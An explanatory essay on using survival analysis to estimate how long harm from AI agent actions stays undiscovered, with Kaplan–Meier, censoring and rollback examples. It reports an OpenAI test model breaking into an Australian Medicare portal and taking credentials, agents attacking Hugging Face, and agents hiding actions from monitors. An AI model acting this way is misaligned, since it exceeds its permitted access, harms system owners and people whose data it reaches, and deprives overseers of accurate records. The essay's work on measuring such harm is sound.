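# Estimating the time until harm from AI agent actions is discovered, with competing risks

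## What does "time to discovering harm" measure?

Time to discovering harm is the interval between an AI agent's action and the moment someone first recognises that the action did damage. An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to run commands, edit records, change settings or send payments. Some of its mistakes are obvious within seconds, others go unnoticed for weeks, and some are never discovered, so estimates of how often agents do harm have to rely on incomplete data. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics developed to study deaths in medicine and breakdowns in engineering, deals with data of this kind.

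On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model under internal test broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a web portal of the government agency that runs Australia's public health insurance. Its task was to research spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI discovered the break-in 54 days later, on 11 August. Both dates come from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). OpenAI's own statement, much of which appears in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), gives only "June" and "mid-August". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives firmer dates, based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. It puts the break-in at about four to five in the morning of 19 June, eastern Australian time, which was still 18 June in the United States, and says OpenAI's security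 team was documenting the incident by 12 August. The interval is 54 days on either calendar, though "by 12 August" allows for a slightly earlier discovery.

### Four moments and one clock

The date an incident "happened" can refer to any of four moments. *Execution* is when the action takes effect in a real system. *Onset* is when the harm begins. *Discovery* is the first dated moment at which someone able to record it recognises that the action caused harm. *Disclosure* is when the people who know tell somebody else, and it can have several dates. For example, OpenAI emailed the agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, and the prime minister spoke publicly about the breach on 23 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The gap between discovery and disclosure reflects how the discoverer behaved, not how hard the harm was to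 see. Treating the email as the discovery would add about a month to the time to discovery in this case.

The discovery date also depends on whose recognition counts. Under the definition above, recognition by OpenAI's security team counts. If only the agency's own staff counted, the date would move to mid-September, when they confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

An analyst has to define harm before dating its discovery. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines incidents as events in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm, such as a leak of private information or an unauthorised purchase. It also cites the OECD's list of harms: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. Analysts could disagree about whether a break-in with no sign of access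 to patient records belongs on that list. The known facts can also change. OpenAI's email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement in IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Discovery therefore came in August if a study counts any unauthorised access, but apparently some time after the email if it counts only the taking of credentials.

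In the Medicare case, execution and onset nearly coincide because the intrusion was itself the harm. Often they are far apart. For example, an agent might delete a supplier's bank details on 3 March, with nothing going wrong until a payment fails on 31 March. On 9 April a clerk traces the failure to the deletion, and on 20 April the company tells the supplier. Discovery comes 37 days after execution but only 9 days after onset.

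Analysts usually start the clock at execution because the system records the time of every action, harmful or not. Only harmful actions have an onset, and someone must usually reconstruct it afterwards, often by guesswork. If the clock started at onset, analysts could not start it for an action whose harm nobody had yet found. The disadvantage of starting at execution is that the measured time combines how long the harm took to develop with how long people took to notice it. In the invented case, the harm took 28 of the 37 days to develop, and better monitoring for failed payments would not have shortened that period.

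Some of the literature on agents measures a different interval. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) counts an agent's successive attempts at a task until the agent finishes, stops safely or produces an effect outside its permitted scope. Time to discovery begins at roughly the point where this count ends.

### All actions, or only the harmful ones

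Two populations can stand behind a sentence such as "half of harms come to light within a month", and they answer different questions.

The first is all executed actions, where an executed action is a tool call or change by an agent that took effect in a real system. Most of them are harmless. An analyst with access to the logs can count them and ask what share has led to a discovered harm within 30 or 90 days. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted by Information Age, and a single run may contain hundreds of actions. A run may also contain failed attempts, which are not executed actions, as when OpenAI's agents tried without success to get past access controls at another Australian body, the Institute of Health and Welfare. Bouke asks evaluators to fix the unit in advance and apply it identically across conditions. Analysts need to do the same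 here, because a rate per run and a rate per action can differ by orders of magnitude.

The second population is harmful actions only. Anyone judging a monitoring system would naturally want to know how long these harms stay hidden, but nobody can list the harmful actions as they occur, because each one joins the list only when someone discovers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents commit 100 harmful actions on one day, of which 50 are discovered after 10 days and 50 after 200. An investigator who collects cases on day 60 finds only the first 50, all with a delay of 10 days, although the true average is 105. Statisticians call this right truncation, meaning that a case enters the data only if it was discovered before the data were collected. Public collections of incidents are truncated in this way, and Ezell and colleagues add that reporting is largely voluntary and leaves out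 sensitive material such as an agent's browser history. An analyst with a log of all actions at least knows how many cases remain unresolved, whereas one with only a list of incidents doesn't know how many cases are missing.

### The vocabulary of survival analysis

*Follow-up* is the period after execution during which a discovery of harm would be recorded. If a company keeps its agent's logs for 90 days and checks customer complaints against them, follow-up lasts at most 90 days, even if harm comes to light on day 120. Follow-up also requires someone in a position to notice harm, so storing logs is not enough. For example, OpenAI went back through its earlier runs only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models, in July.

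*Right censoring* means that follow-up ends before any discovery, though one could still come later. For example, an agent changes a billing setting on 20 March, and no one has reported a problem when the analyst closes the data on 31 March. The analyst knows only that the time to discovery, if discovery ever happens, exceeds 11 days. Methods that use this partial information generally assume *independent censoring*, which means that actions that leave follow-up have the same later chance of discovery as those that remain. This assumption is reasonable when follow-up ends only because the data closed on a set date, but much less so when it ends because customers closed their accounts after something went wrong.

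A *competing event* is one after which the discovery in question can no longer happen. For example, an agent overwrites a table of delivery addresses, and that night an engineer restores the whole table from a backup for unrelated reasons, before any parcel has gone astray. No wrong addresses remain, so we know that nobody will discover one later, whereas we didn't know whether a discovery would follow in the billing setting example.

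The *hazard* is the rate at which events occur among actions that have had none so far. Of 10,000 actions in an invented log, 9,500 are still under observation and without any event at the start of the third week. During that week people discover harm from 19 of them and roll back another 95. The hazard of discovery is then 19 in 9,500, or 0.2 per cent a week, and the hazard of rollback is 1 per cent a week. Each is a *cause-specific hazard*, the rate of one kind of event. Hazards can rise as well as fall. A monthly reconciliation of accounts produces a jump around day 30, and a retrospective review like OpenAI's raises the hazard for thousands of old actions at once. (In incident reporting the word has another meaning. The OECD uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm.)

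The *survival function*, S(t), is the probability that an action has had no event by time t after execution. For agent actions it normally levels off far above zero, rather than falling to zero as it does in studies of human mortality, because most actions have done no harm that anyone could discover. If 99.4 per cent of an agent's payments have had no event after three months, S(3 months) is 0.994. If discovery is the only possible event, 1 − S(t) is the probability of discovery by time t. If rollbacks also count as events, 1 − S(t) is the probability of either event by time t, and the analyst has to divide it between the two.

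### Why the simple ratio is too low

The obvious measure, the number of harms found divided by the number of actions taken, is too low while many of the actions are recent. In the invented example below, an agent's workload doubles each month, and it takes all of a month's actions on the first day. In every batch, people discover harm from 0.2 per cent of the actions in each of the first three months after execution, and from none after that. The agent never gets better or worse. The analyst counts the harms found by 30 June.

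| Month of execution | Actions | Months of follow-up | Harms discovered so far | Discoveries still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| February | 2,000 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| March | 4,000 | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| April | 8,000 | 3 | 48 | 0 |
| May | 16,000 | 2 | 64 | 32 |
| June | 32,000 | 1 | 64 | 128 |
| Total | 63,000 | | 218 | 160 |

The ratio is 218 in 63,000, or 0.35 per cent, but the correct figure for three months is 0.6 per cent. The count of harms is correct, but the denominator includes 48,000 actions that have not yet had three months for any harm to be discovered. Waiting will not help as long as the workload keeps doubling, because new actions keep the ratio low even as more harms are discovered. If the company had installed a safeguard on 1 May that had no effect, it would have appeared to reduce harm, because the ratio would have been 0.6 per cent for actions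 before that date and 0.27 per cent for those after.

One remedy is to use only the batches with at least three months of follow-up. They give the right answer, 90 harms in 15,000 actions, but this discards three quarters of the data. The Kaplan–Meier estimator avoids discarding that data.

No estimator, however, can turn discovered harm into harm. If false alarms are left aside, the probability that an action has led to a discovery by time t is a product:

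P(discovered by t) = P(harmful) × P(discovered by t, given harmful)

A figure of 0.6 per cent could come from an agent that does harm in 0.6 per cent of its actions under perfect monitoring, or from one that does harm in 6 per cent of its actions when people notice one case in ten. The log of discoveries is the same in both cases, so an operator could improve the figure by monitoring less closely. Bouke makes the related point that when agents conceal what they do from a monitor that only observes, the missing events bias the estimated rates downward.

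The Medicare break-in shows how easily an action can stay recorded as "no discovery". The government's own systems had not detected it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" by the agency without the company's email, as reported in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents and was reviewing some 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review reaches back to November 2025, so some of the actions under review had gone most of a year without anyone establishing whether they did harm. Copying files is easy to overlook because the owner still has the originals. At the other extreme,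 Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that altered a user's computer until it was unusable, which is hard to miss.

### Three quantities a reader may want

A last invented example separates three questions that a phrase like "the rate of harm" can conflate. An agent executes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful if left in place. Engineers completely reverse 40 of those 100 during routine rollbacks in the first few days, before the harm takes hold or anyone suspects it. Of the other 60, 15 go unnoticed and 45 are discovered within 90 days. People repair 30 of those 45.

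*Harm discovered in the world as it is* comes to 45 in 1,000 (4.5 per cent). This is called the cumulative incidence of discovery, the probability that someone has discovered harm by time t when rollbacks and other competing events can also occur. A team that must investigate incidents and notify customers needs this number to predict its workload.

*Residual harm* is harm that the actions caused and that nobody has undone, whether or not anyone has discovered it. In this example it consists of the 15 discovered cases that no one could repair and the 15 that no one noticed, which together make up 3 per cent. The people harmed care most about this quantity, but it cannot be calculated from a record of discoveries. Measuring it would require closely examining a random sample of the apparently harmless actions. Fixing a problem after it is discovered does not always reduce residual harm. For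 example, closing the hole in the Medicare portal protects the files from the next intruder but does not undo the fact that the first one read them.

*Harm that would come to light if nothing were rolled back* is the net risk, the probability of discovery by time t if competing events were abolished. It suits a developer who wants to judge the agent separately from the engineers who clean up after it. If people would have discovered three in four of the 40 reversed cases, the same rate as for the others, there would have been 30 more discoveries and the net risk would be 7.5 per cent. But the rollbacks may have caught mainly obvious mistakes, or mainly obscure ones. The net risk could be anywhere from 4.5 to 8.5 per cent, depending on how many of the 40 would have been discovered within 90 days, and we cannot narrow that range using a log of what did happen.

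## How does the Kaplan–Meier estimator treat actions with no discovered harm?

The Kaplan–Meier estimator counts an action with no discovered harm as at risk until its follow-up ends, then excludes it from the calculation for later times without ever counting it as harmless. An action with 45 days of follow-up therefore helps estimate the rate of discovery during those 45 days, but not afterward.

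Kaplan and Meier presented the method in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958), whose examples included patients after an operation and vacuum tubes on a test bench. They credited the idea to a 1912 paper by Böhmer that later writers had apparently forgotten. They called the event a "death" and censoring a "loss", but noted that a "death" could be any event an analyst can sample at random.

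### A chain of conditional probabilities

It is hard to estimate directly how likely an action is to reach day 90 without a discovery when many of the actions are less than 90 days old. The probability can, however, be split into factors that are easier to estimate:

P(none by day 90) = P(none by day 30) × P(none by day 60, given none by day 30) × P(none by day 90, given none by day 60)

We estimate each factor using only the actions that were under observation at the time. An action with 45 days of follow-up helps to estimate the first factor but not the other two. The intervals can be as short as the data allow. For artificial joints, *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* describes the calculation with one-day intervals, multiplying the chance that an implant survives the first day by the chance that it survives the second given that it survived the first, and so on.

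The general formula, also known as the product-limit estimator, is

Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), taken over all discovery times tᵢ up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of discoveries at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number of actions at risk just before tᵢ, meaning those still in follow-up with no discovered harm. A day without discoveries contributes a factor of 1, so the curve is a step function that drops only when someone discovers harm. If one action's harm is discovered on the day another action's follow-up ends, Kaplan and Meier put the discovery first, so the second action still counts in nᵢ.

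In an invented cohort, an agent executed 1,000 actions on various dates. A clerk checks each action 30, 60 and 90 days after execution, and all discoveries of harm happen at these checks. Nobody rolls back any action. If no harm has been discovered from an action, its follow-up ends at the analysis date.

| Days since execution | At risk | Discoveries | Leave before the next check | Factor | Ŝ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
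| 30 | 1,000 | 20 | 280 | 0.98 | 0.980 |
| 60 | 700 | 14 | 186 | 0.98 | 0.960 |
| 90 | 500 | 10 | | 0.98 | 0.941 |

The estimated probability of discovery by day 90 is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.88 per cent. The raw proportion, 44 discoveries in 1,000 actions or 4.4 per cent, is too low because it counts the 466 actions that left before day 90 as if the clerk had checked them three times and found nothing.

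Dropping those 466 actions would be no better, because it would discard recent actions without a discovery but keep recent actions with one. That would leave 44 discoveries among 534 actions, or 8.2 per cent. Kaplan and Meier showed how large this error can be with a hypothetical example of 100 items tested for two years, of which 15 survived, and another 1,000 tested for only one year, of which 250 survived. The product-limit estimate of two-year survival is 12.7 per cent. Leaving out the 250 survivors of the shorter test gives 1.8 per cent, which they called "an absurd result".

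The estimator also corrects the error in the earlier example of the agent whose workload doubled each month, where the raw ratio was 0.35 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent. In the first month after execution there were 126 discoveries among 63,000 actions at risk, in the second month 62 among 30,938, and in the third 30 among 14,940. Multiplying the shares of at-risk actions with no discovery in each month gives exactly 0.994, and subtracting this from 1 gives the correct 0.6 per cent without discarding any data.

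### Who stands in for an action that leaves

Efron proved in *The Two Sample Problem with Censored Data* (1967) that the Kaplan–Meier estimate can also be obtained by redistributing weight, which makes the estimator's main assumption easier to see. Every observation starts with the same weight. Whenever one is censored, its weight is divided equally among all observations with longer follow-up.

In the cohort of 1,000, each action starts with a weight of 1, so the 20 discoveries at day 30 count as 20. Then 280 actions leave, and the 700 that remain share the weight of all 980, so each counts as 1.4 actions. The 14 discoveries at day 60 therefore count as 19.6. After another 186 actions leave, each remaining action counts as 1.92, and the 10 discoveries at day 90 count as 19.2. The total is 58.8 in 1,000, or 5.88 per cent again.

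*On the Role of Volterra Integral Equations* (Strawderman and Baer, 2023) shows that these weights are the same as those in inverse probability of censoring weighting, which statisticians usually trace to a 1992 paper. In that method, each discovery counts as one divided by the estimated chance of still being under observation. Of the 980 actions without a discovery at day 30, 700 (71.4 per cent) stayed under observation long enough for the second check, so each discovery at that check counts as 1/0.714, or 1.4.

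The 280 departing actions affect the final figure only through the 700 that remain, because the estimator assumes that both groups had the same later chance of discovery. This assumption is called independent censoring. The estimate is too low if the departing actions were more likely to lead to a discovery, and too high if they were less likely to. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* (Piovani, Nikolopoulos and Bonovas, 2021) adds that the assumption can be conditional on known characteristics. If an analyst estimates a separate curve for each type of action, the departing payments need to resemble only the remaining payments, not the remaining deletions.

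Censoring at a fixed analysis date can bias the Kaplan–Meier estimate, even though the date has nothing to do with what any particular action did. The actions with the shortest follow-up are always the newest, and they may differ from older ones. *Reporting of loss to follow-up information in randomised controlled trials* therefore lists as a second condition for an unbiased Kaplan–Meier analysis that survival does not depend on when a subject joined the study. Kaplan and Meier gave the example of surgeons who change their technique five years before the data are analysed. Only patients with less than five years of follow-up have had the new operation, so the long-term part of the curve describes the old one.

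Companies replace or retune their agents far more often than surgeons change techniques. An analyst can check whether such changes have affected the rate of discovered harm by comparing recent actions with older ones over a period that both have completed. Suppose that in the invented cohort the company installed a new version of the agent 60 days before the analysis date. The new version executed 292 of the actions and the old version 708. At the 30-day check, the clerk discovered harm from 12 of the new version's actions (4.1 per cent) and 8 of the old version's (1.1 per cent). The total is still 20 discoveries in 1,000 actions, so the pooled curve does not change. But at days 60 and 90 the estimator now uses the old version's results to estimate discoveries for the new version. If the new version continued at 4.1 per cent a month, 11.8 per cent of its actions would lead to a discovery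 by day 90, and the figure for the whole cohort would be 7.0 per cent rather than 5.9.

One remedy is to fit a separate curve for each version, but the new version's curve then stops before day 60 because there are no data yet on its actions beyond that point. We also cannot tell from the comparison at day 30 why the versions differ. The new version may do more harm, or the clerk may have become better at spotting it.

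The analyst could not have made the check without the execution date or similar information. Kaplan and Meier pointed out that no one can detect dependence between events and losses from follow-up times and outcomes alone, because a model with independent losses can always reproduce the same data. They suggested grouping the items by limit of observation, starting date or another variable related to why they leave. For agents, natural choices would be the version number, the type of tool and the customer's account.

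A company-wide review raises a related problem. If staff re-examine every past action on 15 June, they may discover harm from some actions on their 10th day and from others on their 80th. The hazard then depends on the calendar date as well as the action's age, and follow-up that ended before 15 June does not include the review. Separate estimates by month of execution would at least reveal the problem.

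### How precise is the estimate?

The usual variance formula for the Kaplan–Meier estimator is named after Major Greenwood, who published it in 1926 in a report on cancer:

Var[Ŝ(t)] = Ŝ(t)² × Σ dᵢ / (nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ))

The sum arises because the estimate is a product of factors. Each factor is the share of nᵢ actions that passed time tᵢ without a discovery. Its relative variance, which is its variance divided by its square, is dᵢ / (nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)). When we multiply the factors, their relative variances approximately add up.

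In the invented cohort, the three terms are 0.0000204, 0.0000292 and 0.0000408. The last is twice the first, although it involves half as many discoveries, because far fewer actions were still at risk. Multiplying the square root of the sum by 0.941 gives a standard error of 0.0089, or about 0.9 percentage points. The simplest 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 4.1 to 7.6 per cent.

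This symmetric interval works poorly when the probability is close to 0 or 1, as it usually is for agent actions. With only a few discoveries, its lower limit can fall below zero. The manual of the statistics package MedCalc describes a common alternative. The program calculates the interval for log(−log Ŝ), which can be any real number, and then converts the limits back into probabilities. For the invented cohort, this gives 4.4 to 7.9 per cent. The interval extends further above the estimate of 5.9 per cent than below it because there is more room for error above.

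Kaplan and Meier also suggested converting the variance into an effective sample size, the number of actions with complete follow-up that would have given the same precision. Here it is about 690. Only 500 actions were still at risk for the third check, so the actions that left early added some precision, but less than they would have if followed for the full 90 days.

### The end of the curve

The right-hand end of a Kaplan–Meier curve attracts attention because it gives the highest estimated probability of discovery, but it usually rests on the fewest actions. Suppose the invented cohort continues to day 170, when only 20 actions are still at risk and nobody has discovered harm since day 90. If someone then discovers harm from one of the 20, the curve falls by a twentieth of its height, and the estimated probability of discovery jumps from 5.9 to 10.6 per cent, with a transformed interval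 of 4.4 to 24.4 per cent. A single discovery at day 30 would have moved the estimate by only 0.1 percentage points.

*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that late steps in the curve are larger even when events are no more frequent, so a steep drop at the end does not necessarily mean that harm is appearing faster. Readers can judge this only if they can see the number at risk, which Piovani and colleagues advise always printing below the curve.

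If the longest-observed item was a loss, Kaplan and Meier left the curve undefined beyond that point and said only that its value lies between zero and the last value reached. Strawderman and Baer note that the common estimators typically differ only in this tail, but for agent actions the difference there is large. One convention keeps the curve flat, so if follow-up stopped at day 90, the probability of discovery stays at 5.9 per cent forever. Efron's convention treats the longest-observed item as though its event had occurred, which would raise the probability from 5.9 to 100 per cent in one step. Neither extrapolation is based on observations of the agent, so the result is best reported as "5.9 per cent by day 90".

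As noted earlier, curves for agent actions do tend to level off. Medical statisticians meet the same pattern when a treatment cures some patients for good. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe the standard model for it, called a mixture cure model:

S(t) = (1 − p) + p × Sᵤ(t)

For agent actions, p is the share whose harm somebody will eventually discover, and Sᵤ(t) is the probability that the harm from such an action is still undiscovered at time t. As time passes, Sᵤ(t) falls to zero and the curve levels off at 1 − p. If p is 10 per cent, for example, the curve never falls below 0.90. The "cured" share, 1 − p, includes both harmless actions and harmful ones that nobody will ever discover.

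If the curve never reaches one half, there is no median time to discovery, the counterpart of the median survival time that medical papers often report. The analyst can still describe timing within a fixed period. In the invented cohort, 2 of the 5.88 percentage points come at the first check, so about a third of the discoveries expected within 90 days come within 30.

People may still discover harm after a flat stretch in the curve. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues show how the curve's shape can depend on the length of follow-up, using a trial in acute myeloid leukaemia. Over the full follow-up of about seven years, the curve ends in a plateau, with no events for more than a year. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve is still falling and shows no sign of levelling off. The invented cohort's curve looks like the one-year version, because the clerk finds harm in 2 per cent of the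 remaining actions at every check.

An apparent plateau can also be false. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) explains that when some events come very late, the curve can flatten before it reaches its true limit. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) notes that judging a plateau by eye can lead analysts to overestimate the share that will never have the event. According to Mudunkotuwa and colleagues, this is because the data look identical whether a case censored late is immune or just slow.

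Formal tests of whether follow-up is sufficient are meant to improve on judging by eye. An early one, by Maller and Zhou, checks for a long gap between the last event and the end of follow-up. A more recent one, by Selukar and Othus, fits a cure model and estimates the ratio of Sᵤ to S at the end of follow-up. They accept the follow-up as sufficient if this ratio is below 0.05. Since S stays close to 1 for agent actions, the criterion roughly means that fewer than 5 per cent of the eventual discoveries are still to come.

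I would not expect such tests to settle the matter for agents.

The tests rely on the pattern of delays seen so far, which a new decision to review old runs can break. For example, OpenAI's review of runs going back to November 2025 could lead to discoveries long after a curve for those runs had gone flat. Record-keeping can also cause a plateau. If a company deletes its logs after 90 days but the analyst keeps counting the actions as at risk until day 180, the curve will be flat from day 90 whatever the agent did. The analyst should instead end follow-up at day 90.

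### When an audit gives only a range of dates

In the invented cohort, the clerk's check was the discovery, so the date was exact. Often, though, an audit turns up harm that somebody had already recognised without recording when. For example, when an auditor asks warehouse staff about an agent's changes to stock levels, they might say they spotted a wrong figure at some point since the last audit. We then know only that the discovery happened between the two audits, which statisticians call *interval censoring*.

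The easy solution is to use the date of the audit. Kaplan and Meier accepted this for events that happened slightly before an examination, but with quarterly audits the error can be almost three months. This has little effect on the total by a date on which everyone had an audit, but it distorts the timing. A team that audits monthly would seem to learn of harm sooner than a team that audits quarterly, even if staff in both noticed it equally fast.

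Bruce Turnbull's 1976 estimator uses the ranges as they are. It builds on an idea in Efron's paper: start with a guess at the distribution, use it to divide up the ambiguous cases, and repeat until the answer stops changing. In an invented example, an auditor follows 100 actions for 60 days. Staff recognised harm from 6 of them in the first 30 days and from 3 in the second 30 days. They also recognised harm from another 6, but the auditor missed the first audit of these, so the discovery could have come at any time in the 60 days.

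The calculation might begin by splitting the 6 ambiguous cases evenly, which gives totals of 9 early and 6 late discoveries. These totals suggest that early discoveries are more common, so the next round splits the same 6 cases in the ratio 9 to 6, giving totals of 9.6 and 5.4. With further rounds, the totals settle at 10 and 5. The estimated probability of discovery is therefore 10 per cent by day 30 and 15 per cent by day 60. Using audit dates for the ambiguous cases would have given 6 per cent by day 30 and the same 15 per cent by day 60. Turnbull's method assigns the 10 per cent to the first 30 days but does not determine how it is spread across them, so a graph should not draw a precise curve through that period.

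Audit timing also affects how the estimator treats actions with no discovered harm. Suppose that only audits can discover harm, an action was last audited on day 30, and the analyst closes the data on day 55. Harm may have appeared after day 30 without being recorded. Kaplan and Meier's rule is to treat the item as lost just after its last examination, here the day 30 audit. Keeping the action at risk until day 55 would count 25 unobserved days as free of harm.

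### When one investigation reveals many harms

Greenwood's formula treats each action as an independent observation. But agents often repeat a mistake, and someone who traces one wrong change to a misread instruction will probably search for others with the same cause. One investigation can add hundreds of discoveries to the data on a single day.

Suppose that the 20 discoveries at day 30 in the invented cohort all came from an investigation of one customer's account, where the agent had taken no other actions. Without that customer, the estimate for day 90 would have been 4.0 per cent instead of 5.9, a difference of about twice the calculated standard error of 0.9 points.

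When discoveries are rare, the standard error is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of independent discoveries. With 44 independent discoveries, it is about 15 per cent of the 5.9 per cent estimate, which agrees with Greenwood's 0.9 percentage points. If each of the three checks had instead uncovered a single incident, there would be only three independent discoveries, and the standard error would be more than half of the estimate. A fuller calculation, which treats each incident as a block and all other actions as independent, gives 3.2 points. The estimate would then be compatible with true values from near zero to 12 per cent.

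The analyst therefore has to cluster the standard errors, which means measuring how much the result varies between groups of linked actions rather than between single actions. One practical method is the cluster bootstrap. If the data cover 50 accounts, the analyst draws 50 accounts at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the actions for each one, and recalculates the curve. The analyst repeats this perhaps a thousand times and uses the spread of the results as the standard error.

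Choosing the groups takes some judgement. Grouping by incident fits the problem most closely, but an action with no discovered harm normally belongs to no incident. The analyst would have to identify every action that shared the cause, such as all those executed under the same faulty instruction, including those that turned out well. Accounts and repositories (the stores in which programmers keep a project's code) are easier to use because every action already belongs to one, but they are too narrow if a fault spreads across them, as when many customers use the same template. Wider groups solve this problem, but there are fewer of them, and a standard error based on three or four groups is very unreliable. Resampling also cannot account for an incident that has not yet happened. If every account in the data has had few discoveries so far, the interval will be narrow, even if one faulty instruction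 could add several hundred next month.

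## Which endings compete with discovery, and which only stop observation?

In the Kaplan–Meier example, follow-up without a discovery ended only when the analyst closed the data. Real logs contain other endings, such as rollbacks, closed accounts, retired systems and expired records. The analyst must decide which are competing events and which are only right censoring, because a wrong choice biases the estimated probability of discovery.

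We can classify most endings by asking whether the action can still cause harm afterwards, and whether anyone could still discover and record its harm, including damage that has already happened unnoticed. For example, if an agent enters a wrong price and a clerk corrects it a week later, the wrong price can do no new damage, but customers who overpaid during that week may still complain.

The table gives the answers for a study that counts discovery by anyone able to record it.

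| Ending | Can the action still cause harm? | Could anyone still discover and record it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rollback | No | No, because there is no harm to discover | Competing event |
| Partial rollback | Yes, through whatever it left in place | Yes | None; the action stays at risk |
| Account closure | Yes | Often not, because the company stops looking | Right censoring when the company stops looking |
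| System retirement | Usually, because effects may have spread | Only if someone watches the places they reached | Right censoring when nobody is watching; competing event if no effect could outlast the system |
| Expiry of logs | Yes | People may notice damage but cannot trace it to the action | Right censoring at expiry |
| Analysis date | Yes | Yes, but too late for this dataset | Right censoring |

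### Complete and partial rollback

A complete rollback removes every effect of an action before any of them has done harm. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a system exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Backup records can help confirm that the earlier state existed and that someone could restore it. The analyst also needs access logs or records of sent messages to find out whether an outsider had already used the changed data.

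Suppose an agent runs a script that changes customers' email addresses to wrong ones and sends each customer's latest bill to the new address. Restoring the database corrects the addresses, but strangers still have the bills. After a partial rollback like this, the action stays at risk as long as any of its effects could still do harm. *Cordon* (2026), which proposes a transaction system for agents, similarly distinguishes local changes, which a system can restore, from effects that reach the outside world, which it has to delay, audit or compensate for.

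Effects can also remain in other people's work. If staff issue invoices using a discount that an agent set by mistake, resetting the discount does not correct the invoices. Among other faults, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes this pattern, in which a lasting change depends on a provisional change that the agent's workflow later withdraws.

Refunds are usually partial rollbacks too. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that a mistaken payment can't really be undone, only compensated for. A refund returns the money but not any overdraft fee the customer paid in the meantime. It would count as a complete rollback only in a study that defined harm as the amount of the payment.

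The word "rollback" in a log does not prove that the agent's changes were reversed. It may refer only to the agent's context, the text it is working from. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that this text can always be cut back, whereas changes to the world cannot always be reversed. A command can also fail to do what its name suggests. Waghmare and Sufi tested undo procedures on small artificial files and databases. In SQLite, a common database program, the agent's tool made each update permanent at once, so a later ROLLBACK command had nothing to reverse. In Git, which stores successive versions of a project, the undo command removed the latest version, so when a colleague had saved a version after the agent did, the command removed the colleague's version from the project's history and left the agent's in place.

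A successful rollback can cause new damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file from a snapshot, the restore erased a colleague's later edit in all eight tests that had one. Merging the versions instead removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in the four tests where they had changed different paragraphs. Where both had changed the same line, the merge left the file for a person to resolve. If an agent carries out a harmful rollback, that rollback is a new executed action, and its time to discovery is measured separately. If a person carries out the rollback, the study has to state in advance whether the resulting damage counts against the original action.

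Repairs by agents fail often enough for this to matter. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents just after a remote service had made a change but before the confirmation arrived. Across three recovery methods, the agents recovered in 46.7 per cent of the trials that they had completed when uninterrupted. With simple retrying, 53.3 per cent of all trials produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge for one subscription. The main trials used two small open models, but commercial models also recovered from faults less often than they completed tasks.

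Few tools seem to allow a complete rollback. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can call, of which 203 change something outside the agent. Their draft labels rated 31 of these as exactly restorable, 18 as compensable at a bounded cost, 39 as hard to recover and 115 as irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools that included all 31 rated exactly restorable, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 2 tools in the sample kept that rating. These figures count tools rather than actions, so they do not show how often agents take irreversible actions.

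I would treat a rollback as partial until the records show it was complete. This has little downside if follow-up continues, because an action that can no longer lead to a discovery stays among those without one.

### Closure, retirement and expiry

How to treat a closed account depends on what the study counts. Suppose an agent files a customer's tax return with a wrong figure. The customer closes the account on day 20, and the tax office fines them on day 70.

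If the study counts only harm that this customer reports through the account, closure is a competing event because it prevents any later report. If the study counts discovery by anyone, the action stays at risk of discovery for as long as the company's staff audit old returns. If the audits stop when the account closes, the analyst censors the action on day 20. For residual harm, closure only stops the company from observing the customer. The fine is still a harm, but the company would have to contact a sample of former customers to learn of it.

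Medical researchers face the same choice. Kim (2024), in *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*, writes that the choice of competing event should depend on the disease. For example, death competes with serious infection because a patient who dies without an infection will never have one. Other endings only make the event unlikely. Kim describes a transplant study that counted the return of the cancer as a competing event for chronic graft-versus-host disease, in which donated cells attack the patient's body, because patients do not typically have both. An analyst could likewise count a nearly complete rollback as a competing event, but should repeat the calculation with the rolled-back actions still at risk to see whether the answer changes.

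"System retirement" can mean that a company retires the agent or that it retires the system the agent changed. Retiring the agent prevents new actions but leaves the old ones in place, so they stay at risk. (Bouke does count a monitor that halts an agent as a competing event, but in a model that ends roughly where time to discovery begins.)

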